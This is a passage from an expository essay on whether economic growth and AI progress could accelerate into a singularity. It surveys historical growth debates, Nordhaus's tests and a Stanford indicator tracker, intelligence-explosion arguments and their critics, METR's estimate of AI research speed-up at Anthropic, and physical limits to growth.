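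The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours the continuous trend, agreed with much of this in the discussion that followed. He calculated that if the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that rate gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is roughly what the estimates for that period show. A twofold error in the estimated population of AD 1 would therefore be enough to remove the evidence for acceleration between the invention of farming and 1500.

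Christiano still thought the continuous trend more likely. A model with three separate eras has more adjustable parameters than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. The best available data, from 1500 onward, also show growth speeding up over several centuries rather than in one jump.

Garfinkel answered that a transition between two eras could also take several centuries, especially as new methods spread from country to country. He had other reasons to think that the Industrial Revolution was a change of growth regime. It started in Britain, but if population drives ideas, it should have been more likely to start in China, which was about as advanced and had some thirty times as many people. Growth also differs enormously between modern countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times faster than North Korea's for long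 periods, which suggests that institutions can hold growth back and that removing an obstacle can speed it up. Before industry, almost all economies faced the same obstacle, because they relied on plants, animals, wind and water for energy.

These arguments count against a smooth worldwide law more than against Kremer's mechanism, because in a model with large random shocks some region had to be first. Roodman added that Garfinkel had argued against too narrow a claim. The regression excluded Kremer's exponent of 1 but not smaller positive exponents, and any positive exponent leads to a singularity. He also criticised Hanson's eras for having no mechanism. Adding up exponentials that were all growing from the start implies that the beginnings of industry already existed among the first hunters.

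Yakovenko's later finding of a break around 1693 supports a change of regime, but his figures for the centuries before 1800 are reconstructions of the kind Garfinkel distrusts. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and the fit does seem ambiguous. Growth certainly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but the present data cannot settle whether this continued an older trend.

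The answer matters less for the future than one might expect. Garfinkel thought that someone who believed firmly in separate eras, and knew only that growth had jumped twice, should still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues instead that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never see so profound a change happen so quickly again. Two past jumps are too few to rule out either view, let alone to predict when another jump would come.

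### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, instead looked for signs of acceleration in current statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015; published in revised form in 2021) defines the singularity as a boundary that computing and AI would cross, after which economic growth would keep speeding up. Nordhaus thought the main question was how easily information can substitute for the other things firms use, such as labour and ordinary machines.

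Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If it is below 1, the share falls. Suppose computing accounts for 5% of spending and its price falls by 99% while other prices stay the same. Its share rises to 84% if the elasticity is 2, stays at 5% if it is 1, and falls to about 0.5% if it is 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the economy increasingly grows at the pace of computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, the inputs that have not become cheaper hold growth back, however fast computers improve.

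In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) frames the issue as the elasticity of demand for computing. He says this elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that the industry's share of the economy has barely changed. In November 2026 he thought AI was slightly more likely to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, while leaving others largely alone, than to take over the economy. He added that nobody can tell for sure.

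Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching singularity:

1. Capital substitutes easily for labour.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. The share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises.
4. The ratio of capital to output rises, and does so faster and faster.
5. Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
6. More and more productivity growth escapes the standard economic accounts.

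He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, however, and economists at Stanford have since revised the tests.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information share. It drops the first and last tests on his list because the lab could not find timely, consistent measurements. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which could move in either direction. The ratio may rise if companies build many machines before output responds, but it should fall once machines can do nearly all the work, because each unit of capital should then produce more.

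The lab added measures of output, labour productivity, interest rates and energy, which brought the total to 12 indicators for the United States. It also added a measure of how far machines can already produce things without people. This measure traces a dollar spent on a product such as electronics through the whole supply chain to see how much goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour.

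The lab grades each indicator in four steps:

1. It arranges the data so that a rise always points towards a transformation.
2. It fits a straight-line trend, with fluctuations that persist from one period to the next, to the years up to 2019. Most series start in 1997.
3. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 on the assumption that the trend had stopped at its 2010 level.
4. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with those paths. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory. Everything else is neutral.

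On 1 July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation:

| Indicator | Evidence | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but within its historical range |
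| Capital's share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment's share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software's share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
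| Software and research's share of private business capital | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Economists often use total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, as a rough measure of technology. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported two strong, three mild and seven neutral indicators for May 2026, so the July reading was only slightly more favourable.

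If all the trends had stopped in 2010 and only chance were at work, one would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to score mild or strong, and about as many to score contradictory. Six scored mild or strong and none scored contradictory. However, both strong indicators only continued trends older than modern AI. The lab's method counts this persistence as evidence because it holds the trend flat after 2010. That choice is defensible, since a slow transformation would look like a persistent trend, but it means a strong score doesn't show that anything has sped up. The indicators that measure acceleration most directly, growth in output and in productivity, were all neutral.

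### Why the statistics may lag

AI improved enormously over the years these indicators cover, so either it has had little economic effect so far or the effect is slow to appear in the data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that American growth has kept to its old trend, contrary to Kurzweil's expectations, and that the only recent years with growth above 3.5% were 2004, during a housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

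Part of the explanation is that a technology's effect on productivity depends on how many people use it, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it helps, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The article cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. If those workers used it for a tenth of their hours and got 20% more done in that time, output per hour across the economy would be 0.8% higher. Spread over three years, that is less than the ordinary variation in productivity growth. Other changes can produce gains of the same size. Tighter immigration policy, for instance, raised average American productivity by removing workers from low-productivity industries such as farming.

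The economic historian Anton Howes made a related point in the debate over Garfinkel's article. A revolution in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was agriculture. Today farming and manufacturing are such a small part of rich economies that even huge improvements in them have little effect on total output. The same may happen to software. The faster a product's price falls, the smaller its share of total output becomes, unless people buy enough more of it to make up the difference. Whether they do depends on the elasticity that Nordhaus considered decisive.

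Effects can also be large in one group but not show up in the average. In payroll records from 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI but grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Young workers made up only 7.4% of employment in these firms, and employment across all ages grew even in the most exposed occupations. Economists disagree about the cause, and one study attributes the fall in hiring of young people to remote work.

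Firms also need time to reorganise. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the new machines. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that AI will not appear in productivity data until companies stop using it to cut costs and start building new things with it.

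The economist Michael Spence thinks that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). National accounts record mainly what people pay for, so free benefits, such as better advice from a chatbot, could go largely unrecorded. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure of such benefits. But an economy growing at 30% a year, as in Roodman's median forecast for 2043, would double in less than three years, and the extra factories, power stations and goods would be obvious.

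Either a lag or a small effect could explain why AI has barely shown up in the economic data, and the figures would look the same in both cases until the lag ends. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, an effect statisticians could easily overlook. In its extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15%, which they could not easily overlook.

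## Machines that improve machines

Machines that do research could restart Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued for something stronger in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
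2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. (Good left this step implicit.)
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step is sounder than it looks. If people designed the first such machine, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But the size of each improvement doesn't follow from the argument. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10% better, the next one 5% better than that, the next 2.5% and so on. The improvements would continue forever, but no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first.

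Good also compared the machine with one person at a time, whereas thousands of people work on today's AI systems. A single machine slightly better than the best engineer would not outdo a whole company, but its owners could run many copies of it, so this objection weakens Good's argument only a little.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished AI, which is at the human level; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

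1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows for slower change than the word "explosion" suggests.

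He supports the third premise with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking improvements in the example above. If the first improvement is 10%, every later one is at least 10%, and 73 generations produce a thousandfold increase. That takes 73 years if each generation takes a year, and about six if each takes a month.

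Chalmers cited Turing as evidence, writing that a small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers allowed for this point, since his argument works equally well with "design ability" in place of "intelligence" throughout. But the example does not support that version of the argument, because Turing's computers could not design anything.

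### Below one, at one and above one

Economists and AI researchers often replace the proportionality thesis with an equation that has an adjustable power:

speed of improvement = k × A^r,

where A is the level of AI capability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and hyperbolic if r is higher. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

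In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year in every column.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

If the power is only slightly above 1, A takes a long time to become infinite. With r = 1.1 and the same starting rate, it takes 100 years.

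Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the simplest case in 1985, which Ord restates. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

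This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2. The model is useful for seeing how a feedback loop can produce explosive growth, but it requires that by the twentieth doubling the machines design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks its defenders usually offer evidence about the early improvements. Bostrom, for instance, suggested that once engineers had copied a human brain in software, they could quickly simplify the program and make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that the first gains might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect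 them to continue all the way to superintelligence.

Defenders can answer that they don't need growth to continue forever. As Ord points out, a hyperbola might fit AI progress well over a large range of capabilities and then stop fitting. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year. This reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks.

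Thorstad's most important objection is that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips and for the whole American economy. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. For every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them, so machines will face the same difficulty.

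One can accept all of this and still expect an explosion. Ord sets out the reasoning with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here L is the number of researchers, λ is 1 if they never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do, β is the same measure of difficulty as in Bloom and colleagues' model, and δ is a constant. Now suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation then becomes the earlier one with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, which means it can explode even if ideas get steadily harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

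With λ at 1, r is 1.8 for computer chips (β of about 0.2) and −1 for the whole economy (β of about 3). Neither is an estimate for AI software. According to Epoch AI, the usual way to get one is to compare past growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in the research inputs that produced it. If quality grew faster than inputs, returns are strong enough for an explosion.

The result depends on which inputs one counts. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The number of AI researchers has grown much more slowly, which points to an explosion. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments has grown as fast as that for the largest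 training runs, four- to fivefold a year, the same test points against an explosion. If the stock of computers stayed fixed, additional AI researchers would then mostly wait to run experiments.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can slow the whole loop. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole runs only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, power stations and factories, and nobody can speed these up thousands of times overnight. Every way of improving machines also eventually reaches a physical limit. However, a tenfold speed-up is large, and engineers would then concentrate on the remaining tenth. A physical limit matters only if it is close. Bottlenecks remain the harder problem, because some slow steps may stay slow for decades.

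Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein structures. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Part of the answer is that chess ratings are logarithmic. Ord adds, more generally, that if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two scales therefore cannot create or remove a singularity, but it can change whether growth looks exponential or faster than exponential. So Thorstad's figures don't rule out an explosion, but he is right that its defenders need to say what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. Ord doesn't know of an agreed scale for intelligence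 either.

### How much slow tasks hold back

The effect of a bottleneck depends on how easily fast work can replace slow work, the elasticity that Nordhaus considered decisive. Two groups of economists reached very different results in 2026, largely because they assumed different values for this elasticity.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, including software and computer hardware. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI speeds up research on software and chips, which in turn improves AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the drag from diminishing returns to research. Whether they are depends on workers' share of income, how quickly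 returns diminish in each technology sector, and what share of the tasks in each sector machines perform.

Under published estimates of the returns to research, growth becomes explosive if AI automates just 13% of the tasks in every sector, and automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

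These figures assume an elasticity of 1, so that the slow tasks never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and consider bottlenecks important. They found that growth could still explode with bottlenecks, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They note that an economy just past the threshold might need many decades before growth exploded. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

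Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity well below 1, usually at 0.3. Every task is then a weak link, because the tasks that people still do slowly limit total output. To show how much this matters, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

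(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Tasks that a person could do remotely at a computer might make up a third.

| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive computer work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The same formula helps explain the disagreement. Suppose AI does a million times more of the tasks that make up 13% of costs. With an elasticity of 1, output rises about sixfold and keeps rising as AI does more. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 15%, and further increases in AI's work add almost nothing.

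Jones and Tonetti then let machines gradually take over more tasks, including those in research. Growth accelerates in both of their main scenarios. In the first, machines' productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in American private business. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their productivity has grown 9.5 points a year faster than people's. Economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

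The first scenario depends on doubtful estimates of which tasks each industry had automated, and when, which Jones and Tonetti made using ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The scenario also assumes that AI will continue the historical pattern of automation, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny. The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

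Weak links in the economy, such as slow progress in nursing or building houses, would hold back total output but not necessarily delay the next AI model. But research has weak links too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

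### The time around the loop

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system cannot help build its successor until its own development is finished. Ord therefore counts separate rounds of improvement and calls the length of each round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite, although it may grow faster than any exponential. A true singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, requires rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Each round can then add very little, provided the total gain has no upper limit.

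Ord compares two loops. Suppose that capability A starts at 1 in both and that the first trip takes a year.

- In the first loop, trip number n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after little more than two years it has 620 digits. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many trips would take forever, and A never becomes infinite.
- In the second loop, trip number n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After four trips A has reached about 3.1. But the times now add up to about 101 years. Infinitely many trips fit into that period, and the additions to A grow without limit, so A becomes infinite.

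A tiny difference in how quickly the trips around the loop get shorter matters more than an enormous difference in what each trip achieves. Solomonoff's loop easily meets the condition because each trip takes half as long as the one before.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. A new method of making chips takes decades to develop, and a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but such changes soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. He therefore considers it plausible that AI would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially while automation shortens generation times, then exponentially again at a higher rate, and finally level off.

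Nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from growth over a limited period, because the outcome depends on what happens to the loop later. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training. These reports would show whether the loop is getting shorter, though not whether a singularity will follow.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

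In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence about the loop from inside a company. The work took METR eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test results, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

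The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
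| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR offered two explanations for why the result across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

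*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

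Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on the redacted evidence. It also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had already given the public a simplified account in August, when its risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

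The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

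METR's finding makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing important to AI research, but it is much weaker evidence that r is above 1. A good new tool can double a team's speed once without raising it further. For growth to explode, the pace must keep rising as the models improve, and a single doubling cannot show that. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of compounding. The estimated speed-up also depends on the index, and could be larger or smaller if the same test results were put on a different scale.

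### Where a computer can check the answer

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and mathematics has the clearest. Human referees often need months to check a long proof, but a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the formal language Lean was ready the next day.

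On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Claude constructed a counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

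Automatic checking lets developers train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward every correct answer without paying a person to judge it. It also lets the finished model try many approaches to a new problem and discard the failures. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on rewards based on automatic checking, and that performance may level off in fields that lack them.

The proofs show that AI systems can find ideas that experts had missed for decades, so a lack of originality is unlikely to be what holds them back in biology or medicine. But those fields may not advance as quickly as mathematics. If a trial has to follow patients for a year, designing the drug faster won't shorten it. AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test, or by predicting some results well enough to make a trial unnecessary, but people would have to run many trials before they could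 trust such predictions. Another difference is that mathematicians had stated the famous problems precisely long before AI solved them, whereas in much of science the hard part is deciding what to ask.

Ideas in AI research take longer to test than those in mathematics but less time than those in medicine. Computers can score a new training method automatically, but testing it at full scale takes weeks or months on expensive chips. Some of the field's problems are purely mathematical, including how to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, in fewer steps. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and researchers had lowered that power from 3 to about 2.37 over several decades. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes how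 OpenAI's models lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. In November the models also proved that no method can get below 2.25. A lower power doesn't by itself make AI cheaper to train, since earlier record-setting methods saved time only on matrices too large for any real computer.

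## Growth without end and the limits of physics

However intelligent machines become, they will need energy and matter, and they will not be able to travel or send signals faster than light. Techno-utopians usually accept these limits but assume that growth will transform human life before reaching them. Some techno-utopian writers have tried to work out how much growth the limits allow.

### From space colonies to the whole universe

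Like the Russian cosmists before him, Bernal wanted humanity to spread through space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so people who stay on the planet waste nearly all of it. Bernal proposed hollow globes about ten miles across, built mainly from asteroids and other debris, that might each house twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would multiply and compete for sunlight and materials until some left for other stars. He thought people would eventually turn the stars into "efficient heat engines", making the universe last millions of millions of times longer. Bernal conceded that the second law of thermodynamics, by which usable energy always runs down, might still end it. He gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

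In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their energy use, to work out which of them could send large amounts of information across the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) quotes his definitions. Converted into watts, they are:

- Type I uses about 4 × 10^12 watts, close to what humanity used at the time.
- Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10^26 watts.
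- Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

Popular accounts often define Type I as using all the energy available on a planet, which is thousands of times more than Kardashev meant. His types are so far apart that later writers added fractional ones. Ćirković (2016) notes that these gaps already troubled Carl Sagan in the 1970s.

The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than on any particular material, so life could move from flesh into, say, a cloud of charged dust. His argument runs as follows:

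1. A colder creature has the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, each moment of consciousness takes twice as long.
2. Each moment requires a fixed amount of information processing, and the energy this takes is proportional to temperature. At half the temperature, the creature therefore uses a quarter of the power.
3. Cooling alone is not enough, because the maximum rate at which the creature can radiate heat falls even faster, with the cube of temperature. Below some temperature it could not get rid of its waste heat.
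4. It can solve this by hibernating for a growing share of the time while its radiators continue to work.

In Dyson's example, the total amount of experience grows without limit, as the fourth root of the universe's age, but the total energy used is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules to live forever. The Sun emits that much in a little over four hours (Dyson wrote eight hours).

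Endless life on these terms would involve very little growth. The total amount of experience doubles only when the universe becomes 16 times older. Dyson wanted memory to keep growing too, and suggested storing it in ever more precise measurements of quantities such as the angle between two stars. But the capacity of such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time.

His scheme also requires a universe whose expansion is not accelerating, but in 1998 astronomers found that it is. If the acceleration continues, the temperature of empty space will never fall below roughly 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Each moment of consciousness would then require some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy could sustain only a finite number of them.

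Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs. In the last, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation until it fills the universe. He thought the pace would depend on whether anyone finds a way around the speed of light, though no known physics offers one.

### The price of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by not settling space sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom cited an estimate that computers built around a star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and took a human brain to perform about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support

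10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 3 × 10^28 per second. With only biological people, ten billion to a star, each second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

These numbers alone don't show that the absence of all these people is a loss. Bostrom also has to assume that creating a happy life is good in itself, and that the value of such lives adds up however many there are and however late they come. He argued that his conclusion survives some weakening of these assumptions, such as a modest discount on future lives. But many people think that we owe nothing to those who will never exist, and they would not count their absence as a loss.

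Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even for those who accept the premise. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the total potential value. Lowering the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent failure, by one percentage point would more than make up for that loss. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has more reason to hurry, because today's people will die of old age unless technology advances quickly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later authors mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, rather than the loss from delay.

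Bostrom's argument requires an enormous future, but it doesn't require growth to continue forever. Limits on growth therefore do little to weaken it.

### Energy use that grows tenfold each century

World energy use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy extrapolated this growth at 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, from a starting level of 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). At that rate, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth, about 173,000 terawatts or 9,600 times the starting level, in about 400 years.

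The table repeats the calculation for larger targets and other growth rates. The 30% column shows what would happen if energy use grew as fast as the economy does in Roodman's median forecast for 2043.

| Energy use equals | Multiple of today's use | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2.3% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9,600 | 920 years | 400 years | 35 years |
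| The Sun's whole output | 21 trillion | 3,080 years | 1,330 years | 117 years |
| 100 billion Suns, roughly a galaxy | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5,630 years | 2,430 years | 213 years |

The starting level of energy use makes little difference. Murphy's first version, published on his blog Do the Math in 2011, began at 12 terawatts, which moves each date in the 2.3% column by only 18 years. Better technology also adds little time. In that version, solar panels with 20% efficiency covering all the world's land would supply about 7,000 terawatts, enough for 275 years of growth. Raising their efficiency to 100% would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55.

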